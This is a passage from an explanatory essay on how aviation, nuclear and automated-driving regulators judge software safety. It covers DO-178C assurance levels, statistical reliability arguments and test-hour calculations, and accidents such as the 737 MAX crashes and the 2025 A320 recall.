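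Since nobody can exclude such a mistake, engineers also use the architecture of the aircraft to limit its effects. One option is a monitor, a small separate program that shuts off the main computer if any elevator command exceeds safe limits. The monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which a backup can cover. Rushby explains in slides on the same subject that the manufacturer may then be able to use a level C main program with a level A monitor, instead of a level A main program. Most of the effort then goes into the smaller program, which is easier to check thoroughly. The manufacturer must also guard against false alarms, since an unnecessary shutdown has its own risks.

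Partitioning serves a similar purpose when several functions share one computer. The operating system separates their memory and processing time so that a fault in one program can't corrupt another. RTCA also discusses running several different versions of a program. The Knight and Leveson experiment showed that engineers can't assume such versions fail independently, but using them may still catch some mistakes.

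### The argument the standard leaves unstated

DO-178C lists what a manufacturer must achieve but does not explain why achieving it makes an aircraft safe. Holloway and Graydon tried to recover the reasoning from the text. They wrote it as an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports a series of claims. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

At level D, the main argument is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety because its high-level requirements properly reflect the system requirements given to the software, and the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. The higher levels keep this argument and add checks to justify more confidence in it.

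The argument draws a conclusion about safety from two premises about correctness, but Holloway and Graydon note that correctness does not generally imply safety. Here the inference holds only if the system requirements already include everything needed to make the software safe. DO-178C leaves those requirements to a separate safety process, which also assigns the design assurance level. If that process gets the requirements wrong, a manufacturer can fully comply with DO-178C and still produce software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement. The elevator limit of five degrees would be an example.

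For most groups of objectives, Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C or its companion document of why meeting them would be enough. The committee that developed DO-178C had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but often disagreed about why, and they disagreed even more about why particular objectives belonged to particular levels.

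Holloway and Graydon still find the main argument reasonable in outline, provided the safety process works. They think judging the supporting arguments requires the details of an actual product. They did not try to quantify the argument's strength, because they would have had to guess how effective each objective was.

### From correctness to a failure rate

The lack of a rationale matters most when a level is taken to imply a probability. The allowed probability of a catastrophic failure condition is a hundredth of that of a hazardous one. In DO-178B, moving from level B to level A adds one objective and requires independent checks on eleven more. Nothing in the standard shows that the extra work makes software fail a hundred times less often, or that level A software fails no more than once in a billion hours. Rushby calls it a conundrum that regulators want lower rates of failure but the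 objectives provide more evidence of correctness.

He develops a possible answer from earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. Call a program perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is stricter than correctness, because a program that correctly follows a bad requirement is not perfect. More checking can't tell us directly how often a program will fail, but it can reasonably increase our belief that the program is perfect. Since a perfect program never fails,

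P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect).

The probability of imperfection can mean a degree of belief that a particular program is imperfect, or the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same purpose with the same checks.

In Rushby's account, aviation in effect treats the probability that imperfect software will fail as 1, so all the required confidence has to come from the development process. To reach 10^-9, no more than one in a billion comparable level A programs could be imperfect, which is no easier to verify than the failure rate itself.

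Rushby doubts that level A achieves anything like this. He suggests that the overall failure rate may be nearer 10^-7, and that the extensive testing of complete aircraft may account for a factor of 10^-3. Level A would then need to contribute only 10^-4, or one imperfect program in 10,000. These figures are rough guesses, and the formula strictly applies to failures per demand rather than per hour. But they show that a good safety record alone would not establish how much the levels contributed to it.

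Researchers could not settle the matter by counting remaining faults either, because software of this quality should reveal almost none to count, with no faults in its final checks and no failures in service. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, therefore proposed experiments to test the theory that links confidence in a program's perfection to its future performance.

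A regulator who wants a number can use the same formula. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that a reactor's protection software is imperfect and ask for enough testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If they accepted that good development left at most a one-in-ten chance of imperfection, tests would only have to support a failure probability of one in 100. That would cut the number of failure-free demands needed from the earlier 4,600 or so to about 460.

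## Where do regulators still set numbers for software?

Aviation declined to put a failure rate on software, but standards bodies and regulators in other industries still set probabilities for systems that run on software, including chemical plants, nuclear reactors and driverless vehicles. Most of these numbers cover a complete safety function or vehicle, and engineers rarely demonstrate one for the software alone. The main exception is reactor protection, where the reliability target is modest and testers can put the software through thousands of repetitions of the event it must respond to.

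### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions, the actions a system must carry out to prevent harm, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. The four grades are called safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest.

Each level has two numerical bands. One limits the probability of failure on demand for functions that a plant needs less than once a year, and the other limits the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use. Annex D of the standard gives the amount of failure-free history that existing software would need to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor point out that the annex is only informative, so nobody has to follow it.

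| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands for 95% / 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% / 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million / 460 million |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million / 46 million |
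| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 300 / 460 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million / 4.6 million |

These figures follow from the earlier formula for the length of a clean test, and at level 4 they lead to the same 4.6 billion hours that made testing hopeless for aviation. One cell in Daniels and Tudor's copy of the table does not fit the formula. For level 1 in continuous use, at 99 percent confidence, they print 4.6 × 10^5 hours. The calculation gives ten times as much:

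ln(100) ÷ 10^-6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^6 hours.

The printed figure can't be right, because it is smaller than the 3 million hours needed for only 95 percent confidence. The table above uses the corrected value.

All the figures correspond to the strict end of each band. In *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices works through level 2 in continuous use. Supporting the band's lower rate, 10^-7 per hour, takes 30 million hours at 95 percent confidence, whereas the upper rate would take only 3 million. The engineer suggests that the standard's writers may have chosen the stricter rate to give a component a tenth of the safety function's allowance, since it is only part of that function.

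The confidence level matters almost as much. ISO 26262, a related standard for cars, requires only 70 percent confidence, which cuts the required hours from 30 million to 12 million. A regulator who sets a failure rate without a confidence level therefore leaves much of the requirement unspecified.

### Numbers for the function, methods for its software

Suppose the relief-valve function has to meet level 2. Engineers estimate how often its sensors, circuits and valve will fail, and show that the result falls within the band. For the software, they usually follow a list of development methods that the standard recommends for level 2. Ladkin and Littlewood call it an apparent oddity that the function has a reliability requirement but nobody has to demonstrate its software's reliability.

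This is close to what aviation does, except that the definition of a safety integrity level includes a number. That makes it easy to assume that software developed to level 2 fails less than once in a million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the software does inherit a reliability requirement from the function, and that showing it meets that requirement should be routine. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown this to an assessor's satisfaction.

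Annex D applies when a company wants to use software that wasn't developed to the standard but has run for years without trouble. Engineers call such software "proven in use". Level 2 requires 46 million failure-free hours, which about 5,250 devices would accumulate in a year, but the hours count only under strict conditions.

One condition is that the software must receive the same distribution of inputs in its new job as in its old one. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating history contains no such combination, because the developer saw no reason to record maintenance sessions. If the combination occurs in the new application, the software will fail, even though every other input matches the record.

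The record must also include every failure, and Analog Devices lists several reasons why it may not. Customers tolerate glitches and don't report them, particularly when the fault vanishes before anyone can reproduce it. A redundant part of the system may hide a failure. The operating hours can also be wrong, because a company that counts from the date of sale will include spares sitting in a storeroom.

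Daniels and Tudor also object to the way companies collect the hours. Running a million copies for an hour each counts as a million hours, but gives little reason to think that one copy will run for two hours. A fault that builds up over time, such as a counter approaching its limit, would never appear.

A decade before his paper with Littlewood, Ladkin reached a harsher conclusion in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005). The best delivered software he knew of, a smart-card system of 100,000 lines, had about 0.04 defects per thousand lines, or about four in total. He argued that such a record can't justify confidence in a failure rate below one in a million hours, and that practical testing can't supply the missing confidence. He advised the industry to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates.

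Companies, including those in aviation, still want to use operating history as evidence that software is safe. Daniels and Tudor report pressure to accept off-the-shelf and open-source software in safety-critical systems based on its operating history. RTCA and EUROCAE have directed a joint committee to write guidance on the subject.

### Reactor protection

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they reach dangerous levels. Because many such systems reset after each demand, statistical testing suits them better than it suits most software.

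Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, was an early test of whether a regulator would accept software in this role. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a British energy minister telling parliament in 1991 that the station would have a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system that did not use computers. The nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to run until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. Each system had four redundant channels and acted only when at least two agreed.

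*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) cites engineers' numerical estimates of the primary system's reliability from the 1990s. The figure usually quoted is about 10^-4 failures per demand, but Ashmore doesn't state it, so it should be treated with caution. Engineers would need 30,000 failure-free demands to support that figure with 95 percent confidence, or 46,000 for 99 percent. At one minute per simulated demand, a single test rig could complete 46,000 in about 32 days.

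In slides for EDF Energy, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, Kuball (2024) describes how such statistical testing works. Engineers build an operational profile, a model of the situations in which the device would have to act, called demands, and how often each would arise. A program then draws tests at random from the profile. If a loss of coolant flow accounted for 60 percent of expected demands, about 60 percent of the tests would begin with one. Each test must be independent of earlier tests, and a separate checker must catch every wrong response. Engineers then use the number of tests without a failure to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure on demand, at a chosen level of confidence.

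The tests cover only sequences of faults that engineers thought to include in the profile, so 46,000 successes provide no evidence about any others. British practice therefore does not rely on testing alone. According to Kuball, assessors examine how the manufacturer developed the device, and the operator or its agent then gathers additional evidence for the specific application. At Sizewell B, this work included a retrospective static analysis, in which engineers examined the code without running it (Ward 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*).

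Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took a similar approach to a later reactor design, the UK EPR. It required the designers to justify the reliability figures for the protection systems separately and in combination. The combined figure needs its own justification because both systems might, for example, take readings from the same faulty sensor. A secondary system without computers can't share a programming mistake with the primary one, but its designers could still have misunderstood the plant in the same way.

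British assessors are also wary of operators who combine several small claims for low-integrity computer systems into one large claim. They scrutinize such systems more closely if the combined claim is better than about one failure in ten demands. A research report for ONR reviewed methods from several industries, including some developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and concluded that no single method was enough to estimate software reliability accurately. The commission has declined to accept a numerical reliability goal as the sole way of meeting its requirements for safety computers.

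Some nuclear rules set a number for a whole safety function. An older report from the Finnish regulator, STUK, quotes a requirement that an emergency shutdown fail on fewer than one demand in 100,000, "with a good confidence". To support that figure at 95 percent confidence, a single computer system would have to respond correctly to 300,000 test demands without a failure. Two different systems could reach it with far fewer tests each, but the operator would then have to justify assuming that they fail independently.

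### Why an approximate number can be useful

Ashmore, who worked at the British government's defence laboratory, argues that leaving software out of the calculation has a drawback. In his example, an accident happens if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails at a rate of 10^-2 and C at a rate of 10^-5.

Analysts sometimes enter an implausibly low failure rate for the program, such as 10^-31. A and B together then contribute almost nothing, and the engineers spend their effort on improving C. But if the evidence only supports 10^-2 for the program, the pair contributes

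10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-4,

which is ten times the contribution of C. The engineers should have been improving A or B. Even an estimate good to within a factor of ten would have shown them where the risk lay.

A small enough program can also be tested on every possible input. Ashmore's team ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2^27 (about 134 million) possible inputs. A 32-core machine could test all of them in less than four hours, provided the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Ashmore accepts that this won't work for most software. For continuously running programs, he thinks it is barely plausible to complete even the 4.6 million hours of testing needed to support a rate of one in a million.

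### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

Automated driving is much harder to test than reactor protection, because the software acts continuously in traffic that never repeats exactly. The EU has still published a number for it in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the requirements an automated driving system must meet before an authority can approve a type of fully automated vehicle. A footnote in Annex II gives 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for introducing these systems to the market.

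The figure of 10^-7 in the regulation's footnote is not binding, and guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) confirms that it is an example. The binding text requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. The vehicle must be free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that it leads to the same result. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the regulation in March 2026, left the footnote unchanged.

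The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, objected to this arrangement while the rules were in draft. It argued that letting manufacturers define the criteria would let them decide how safe their own vehicles had to be, and that authorities should set the acceptable level instead. A fixed limit would answer that objection, but the same limit would have to suit both a slow shuttle on a private site and a lorry on a motorway.

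The 10^-7 in the EU footnote happens to match the limit that Concorde's certifiers set for severe accidents from all aircraft systems combined. The two are not equivalent, since the EU limit is on deaths and Concorde's was on accidents. But the EU figure is also a total, covering the whole driving system, whereas the better known 10^-9 is the share allotted to a single failure condition.

A direct test would still take a long time. If each death counts as a separate event, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death for 95 percent confidence. The EU's small-series scheme allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year, although the 2026 amendment makes unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The manufacturer would also want to update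 the software during that time.

Manufacturers therefore need to estimate the risk from more frequent events. In one method that the JRC describes, engineers simulate many versions of each traffic scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. For one scenario,

deaths per hour = occurrences per hour × probability of a death in each occurrence.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a million varied simulations of this scenario produce 20 deaths. The scenario contributes

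10^-3 × (20 ÷ 1,000,000) = 2 × 10^-8 deaths per hour,

or a fifth of the suggested limit. This calculation depends on a realistic simulation and an accurate count of how often pedestrians step out. The JRC notes that crash databases seldom match the conditions in which a particular vehicle will operate, and contain few of the most severe crashes.

A second method replays complete recordings of real trips through the current software. Engineers can look for collisions it would have caused and for near misses, which they turn into new simulated scenarios. But other road users in a recording can't react to what the new software does, so the further it departs from the recorded trip, the less engineers can learn from the recording.

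The JRC also accepts road testing in which engineers break a rare failure down into more common ones. If a camera misses a pedestrian with probability 10^-4 and a radar does so with probability 10^-3, both will miss the same pedestrian with probability 10^-7, provided their failures are independent. But heavy rain could impair both sensors at once, just as difficult inputs caused separately written programs to fail together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

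None of these methods can measure the risk from a situation that nobody has imagined or recorded. The JRC warns that simply adding up the remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because they come from rare and unusual conditions, and it recommends combining the numbers with qualitative arguments. The regulation also treats its number as one part of a safety case. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle does not increase risk compared with human drivers, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so good performance on motorways can't offset collisions with cyclists. The approval authority inspects the hazard analysis and test plans, carries out spot checks, and tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic. The manufacturer must also operate an audited safety management system and report incidents after the vehicle enters service.

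### When a number can be checked

| Software | Number | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | Can testers repeat a demand from a known state? | Can testers see each failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 10^-9 per hour for a catastrophic failure condition; none for the software itself | 3 billion hours | Seldom, because earlier inputs affect later behaviour | Only by checking a continuous stream of outputs |
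| Reactor protection | About 10^-3 to 10^-4 per demand | 3,000 to 30,000 demands | Yes | Yes, it either orders a shutdown when needed or does not |
| Automated driving in the EU | 10^-7 deaths per hour, as an example | 30 million hours | Only in simulation | Collisions yes, but many errors of perception no |

Whether a numerical limit can be tested depends mostly on its size. If aviation required flight software to fail less than once in 10,000 hours, ten copies running at once could supply the necessary 30,000 failure-free hours in about four months. But it would be hard to show by testing that a reactor protection system had a failure probability of 10^-9 on demand, even if the system reset reliably after each test. At one test a minute, the 3 billion demands needed would take about 5,700 years. Regulators can set a testable number for reactor protection partly because the software doesn't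 have to provide all of the safety. The reactor seldom needs an emergency shutdown, and a second system can order one if the first fails.

Repeated demands matter because they let testers produce evidence before anyone is at risk. Engineers can test a reactor's protection system this way because they know fairly well what it will have to handle. Traffic presents many more kinds of situations, so driving simulations need a lot of support from road data.

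Engineers can also learn from minor failures when these are visible and common. A driverless fleet will have many scraped bumpers and near misses for every death, so engineers can study these long before they have enough data on deaths. They have to assume that minor and fatal crashes have similar causes, but a vehicle that rarely scrapes a bumper may still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

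### Machine-learned components in aircraft

Machine learning has reopened the question in aviation. Engineers can trace each piece of conventional code to a requirement, but they cannot do the same for the individual values in a neural network that has learned to find runways from thousands of labelled camera images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledged in a 2026 paper that learned behaviour is hard to specify by passing requirements down from the aircraft to the component. The agency still does not accept AI as a reason to lower safety expectations.

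EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to data and training. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that descends from requirements to code and rises through increasingly broad tests. EASA describes learning assurance as a W, which adds a second descent and rise. For the runway detector, engineers would specify what the network must recognise, check that the images cover the intended conditions, train the network and verify the trained model. They would then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion might change its behaviour.

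EASA is still preparing these rules. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in late 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal contains a general framework for systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the different areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has released a draft of its third concept paper, which covers more advanced automation, including operations where no human is present, and additional techniques such as reinforcement learning. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August 2026.

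The proposal keeps aviation's practice of adjusting rigour to potential harm. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework builds on development assurance and places stronger requirements on the most critical uses. EASA also intends to limit how critical the first AI systems may be, and to prohibit safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. The ban has a statistical benefit too, because evidence about a model that changes during operation would soon be out of date.

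SAE International, which writes engineering standards, and EUROCAE have collaborated on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes between systems that finish learning before they enter service and those that continue learning afterwards.

Learning assurance needs statistics because engineers usually evaluate a trained model by measuring its errors on examples it has not seen. Suppose the runway detector makes no mistakes on 46,000 new images, drawn at random from the conditions in which it will fly. Engineers can then be 99 percent confident that its error rate is no more than one in 10,000 images. But a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector at that limit could average 3.6 errors an hour. The rest of the system has to catch them, for example by comparing the detected runway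 with the aircraft's known position. Engineers can't rely on the next few images to correct an error, because the same glare or snow may affect them all.

A performance target of this kind can therefore be part of the evidence for a learned component, alongside an assurance level, but it does not establish a failure rate near 10^-9. EASA limits the harm that early systems can cause, so it can decide later what evidence would be enough for a learned component whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

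## Have design assurance levels worked?

RTCA designed the levels to ensure that software meets its requirements, and they have an excellent record at that. They have done less to ensure that the requirements are safe, and several airliners have crashed after their software followed unsafe ones. It is unclear how much of the good record comes from the levels, because companies, regulators and pilots would have prevented some accidents without them.

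### The safety record

In 2022, Daniels and Tudor reported that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements correctly. The standard was then about 30 years old, and some 27,000 commercial jets were in service. They concluded from this that meeting the standard's objectives is enough for the software side of certification.

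A decade earlier, Rushby wrote more simply that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, made nearly the same statement about software failure. Since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the claim has been defensible only with the qualification about requirements. Even then, it covers only the loss of an aircraft. Rushby knew of one software-related accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, and he called some of the flaws behind them egregious.

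Even a perfect record would be too short to show that software meets the 10^-9 limit, as with the imaginary fleet. By 2014, the Airbus A320 family had completed more than 62 million flights. If every flight had used identical software without a failure, the record would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the probability of failure was no higher than about 5 × 10^-8 per flight.

The record also leaves out accidents that software prevented. Rushby gives the example of enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into terrain. Such crashes used to cause about half of all aviation deaths, and the warning systems have largely eliminated them. A regulator that refused to approve software without a proven failure rate would have kept these systems out of the cockpit.

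### Accidents caused by unsafe requirements

In September 1993, an A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. Its ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing, deployed late. A requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In the earlier spoiler example, a programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", and a level A test exposed the mistake. At Warsaw, the "and" was in the requirement, so a test derived from it would have passed.

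Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo in July 2007. One of its thrust reversers was out of service, and the pilot moved only the other engine's lever into reverse. The software would deploy equipment for slowing the aircraft only if both levers were at idle or reverse. Daniels and Tudor count this requirement, like the one at Warsaw, as a contributing factor rather than the sole cause.

The 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved a function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Daniels and Tudor point out that the software implemented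 its requirements correctly.

The mistake began with the hazard assessment. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". This classification depended on pilots promptly recognising and correcting the problem. Boeing had tested their response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated a false sensor reading, which would also set off several other warnings. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, rather than the four seconds assumed in official guidance, and had described the outcome as catastrophic.

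A catastrophic classification would have changed the design, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing would have had to design for the possibility that the one sensor was wrong. A higher software level alone would have helped much less, since most of the extra work would have gone into confirming that the code matched the same requirements.

Oversight did not catch the mistake either. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, which the House committee said created inherent conflicts of interest. Rushby had defended this kind of delegation in 2011, arguing that company engineers know their systems best. The MAX shows that this knowledge doesn't help much if reviewers share the designers' assumptions.

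Rushby had already seen the same pattern in reports of lesser incidents. Essentially all the flight software failures he knew of came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. He thought the weak point was the step where engineers turn system requirements into software requirements. Besides monitors, he suggested automated tools that check whether the requirements satisfy stated safety properties.

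Daniels and Tudor also want more mathematical checking of requirements. In a 2018 trial they describe at Warwick University, three people used different methods to look for 48 errors planted in the requirements and designs of six car functions. All three found every error. The person using a formal tool also found one that nobody had planted, and worked 60 to 80 percent faster. Tudor's company makes the tool, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The trial also tested only how well people found known kinds of error, while catching the problem with MCAS required someone to question an assumption about pilots.

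### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose pitched down without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the investigation summary on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The nose probably dropped as control switched between two of the elevator and aileron computers, which move surfaces on the tail and wings.

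Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor, which engineers call a single event upset. The particle strike is a random hardware event, but EASA states that a software update introduced the susceptibility. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

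EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order of the previous November, describes a worst case in which the elevators move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. That would normally count as a catastrophic failure condition. Industry sources quoted in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) said the recall involved some 6,000 jets, more than half of the global fleet. Airlines had to return the computers to the previous software version, by replacing or modifying them, before the next passenger flight.

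Avionics engineers have long known about these upsets. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that their main defence is redundancy. Three channels do the same calculation, and a vote overrules the one that a particle has disturbed. Software can add a second defence. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

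Daniels suspects that the new A320 version added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its developers did not protect the function's data well enough. He says this is a guess. The NTSB was still investigating when he wrote and had not published a cause. If the requirements did not call for that protection, the case resembles Warsaw and the MAX. If they did and the programmers failed to provide it, the case would count against the levels in the area where their record has been strongest, though the claim about hull losses would hold either way.

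Engineers were most surprised that the earlier version had been sound. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list exchange with Daniels (2025), Ladkin remarked that the developers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. Thales, which makes the computer, had reportedly told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. One company can thus be responsible for a computer and another for its software, which makes it easier to overlook a protection that depends on both.

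The recall also shows how well the industry responds to incidents. Airbus and the regulators ordered a fleet-wide change 29 days after an event in which nobody was seriously injured. They could do so because airlines report such events, investigators can recover the flight data, and the manufacturer knows which software version each aircraft carries. DO-178 contributes the careful version records, but most of the rest comes from other parts of aviation's safety system.

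### Why the record does not prove that the levels work

Nobody can compare accident rates with and without development assurance, because regulators can't let airlines carry passengers on aircraft whose critical software was developed without it. Comparing the levels with one another doesn't help much either. If engineers have classified the hazards correctly, a failure of level D software can't destroy an aircraft, however badly the software is written. So we can't infer from the lack of hull losses whether level A produces better software than level D.

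Daniels acknowledged this gap in 2014. After 22 years, he knew of no public data on how many defects remain in level A software, how the levels differ, or what individual objectives achieve. He did cite one comparison, Andy German's published results from static analysis of avionics software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B. Even code in the language with the lowest anomaly rate contained one anomaly per 250 lines.

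This is weak evidence against the levels. Anomalies in code don't always cause failures, and the study covered only one aircraft type. DO-178B also sets nearly the same objectives for levels A and B, so they may well produce similar code. But the result doesn't support the idea that level A software is a hundred times more reliable than level B software.

Daniels proposed an experiment to get better data. One team would take an existing open-source program and verify it to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C and then do the additional work for levels B and A. Researchers would count the defects found at each stage and compare them with the effort spent. This would show which activities find defects, though not how many accidents those defects would have caused. Daniels wanted the data because companies were pressing to drop some objectives to save money, and they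 might drop one that matters if nobody knows why the standard works.

Rushby offers several explanations for the record that don't depend on the content of the standard:

- Investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and their findings shape later designs and rules.
- Passenger aircraft are much alike, and major changes arrive in generations 10 or 20 years apart, so a common standard suits them and committees have time to revise it.
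- Few companies develop aircraft systems. Most have long experience and a strong safety culture, and are likely to follow the purpose of a standard as well as its letter.
- Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a hazard will go unnoticed between two systems.

Pilots are another part of the explanation, because a crew that recovers from a software failure keeps it out of the hull-loss statistics. Daniels recalled a Boeing 777 that pitched up and down near Perth after a unit supplying air and motion data failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worried that crews were becoming less able to recover from such failures as they relied more on automation.

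The pattern of failures gives some evidence that the levels themselves help. Safety culture, experienced companies and slow change should reduce mistakes in both requirements and code. Yet almost all the known failures come from requirements, while DO-178 concentrates on checking that code implements the requirements, which is the pattern we would expect if the checking worked. But there are few cases, and Daniels and Tudor quote Nancy Leveson's general observation that software-related accidents usually come from flawed requirements, so the same pattern might appear without DO-178.

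EASA, the European regulator, has been reluctant to rely on the levels alone for flight controls. Daniels and Tudor describe a meeting at which EASA said it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all flight controls. It wanted further protection, such as a different design for the backup. The two engineers dispute the basis for this policy, because EASA set it out in a draft that it never formally issued, and the draft relied on a position paper that its authors later withdrew. The FAA also took a different view. But EASA had access to the industry's engineers and records, and it still did not consider a level A process sufficient protection against the worst outcome.

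Rushby's explanations also imply that the record could get worse without any change to the standard. He saw companies outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of aviation safety, and manufacturers supervising their suppliers less closely. He also cited an estimate that flight software doubles in size every two years. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in ten years, and so would the number of faults if the rate of faults per line stayed the same.

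### Long service and small changes

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that tests and calculations can't establish the extreme reliability of airliners in advance, because engineers can never be sure that a test represents every relevant condition of service. He argues that manufacturers achieve this reliability by changing their designs cautiously and correcting them after failures over an enormous number of flights. In his view, an airliner is reliable largely because it resembles earlier ones whose weaknesses have already been found.

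Downer's argument is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's view that only long use can reveal such reliability. It also explains how aviation can be so safe when nobody can verify the numbers in its safety assessments. If he is right, a new industry could copy aviation's paperwork and still have far more accidents, because it would lack decades of service with a stable design.

One objection is that aviation has sometimes changed quickly. When the A320 entered service in 1988, computers linked the pilot's controls to the surfaces on the wings and tail, while earlier airliners had relied mainly on mechanical connections. An old program's record also provides little statistical evidence about newly written software that replaces it. If the new software performs well in its first years, careful development, testing and backup systems must be much of the reason. A supporter of Downer could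 reply that the engineers learned what to build and test from earlier aircraft.

A change that looks small can also be dangerous. MCAS was one added function on an aircraft family that had been flying since the 1960s, and the faulty A320 software was an update to a long-serving computer. Both cases suggest that resemblance to a proven design can make engineers too confident about what is new. They also show that people can be hurt while engineers learn from problems in service. Airlines kept flying the MAX after the first crash, and the second came less than five months later.

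Downer's explanation is compatible with the levels. Engineers learn from service experience which requirements to write, and development assurance helps ensure that the next program follows them. Determining how much confidence each contributes is hard and requires some way to combine them.

### From assurance to a failure probability

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed such a method in 2014. They start from the idea described earlier, that checking a program raises the probability that it is free of dangerous faults. Let p be that probability, and let q be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. If the flights are independent,

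P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

The first term covers a fault-free program, which survives any number of flights. The second covers a faulty program that happens not to fail.

Suppose assurance justifies p = 0.99, and a faulty program would fail on one flight in 10,000. The probability of completing 10,000 flights without a failure is about

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.37 ≈ 0.994.

Over 100 million flights, a faulty program would almost certainly fail, so the second term is close to zero. The result is still at least 0.99. Assurance can therefore support a prediction for the entire life of an aircraft type without anyone measuring a rate near 10^-9. The same figures limit the average failure probability on a single flight to 0.01 × 10^-4, or one in a million.

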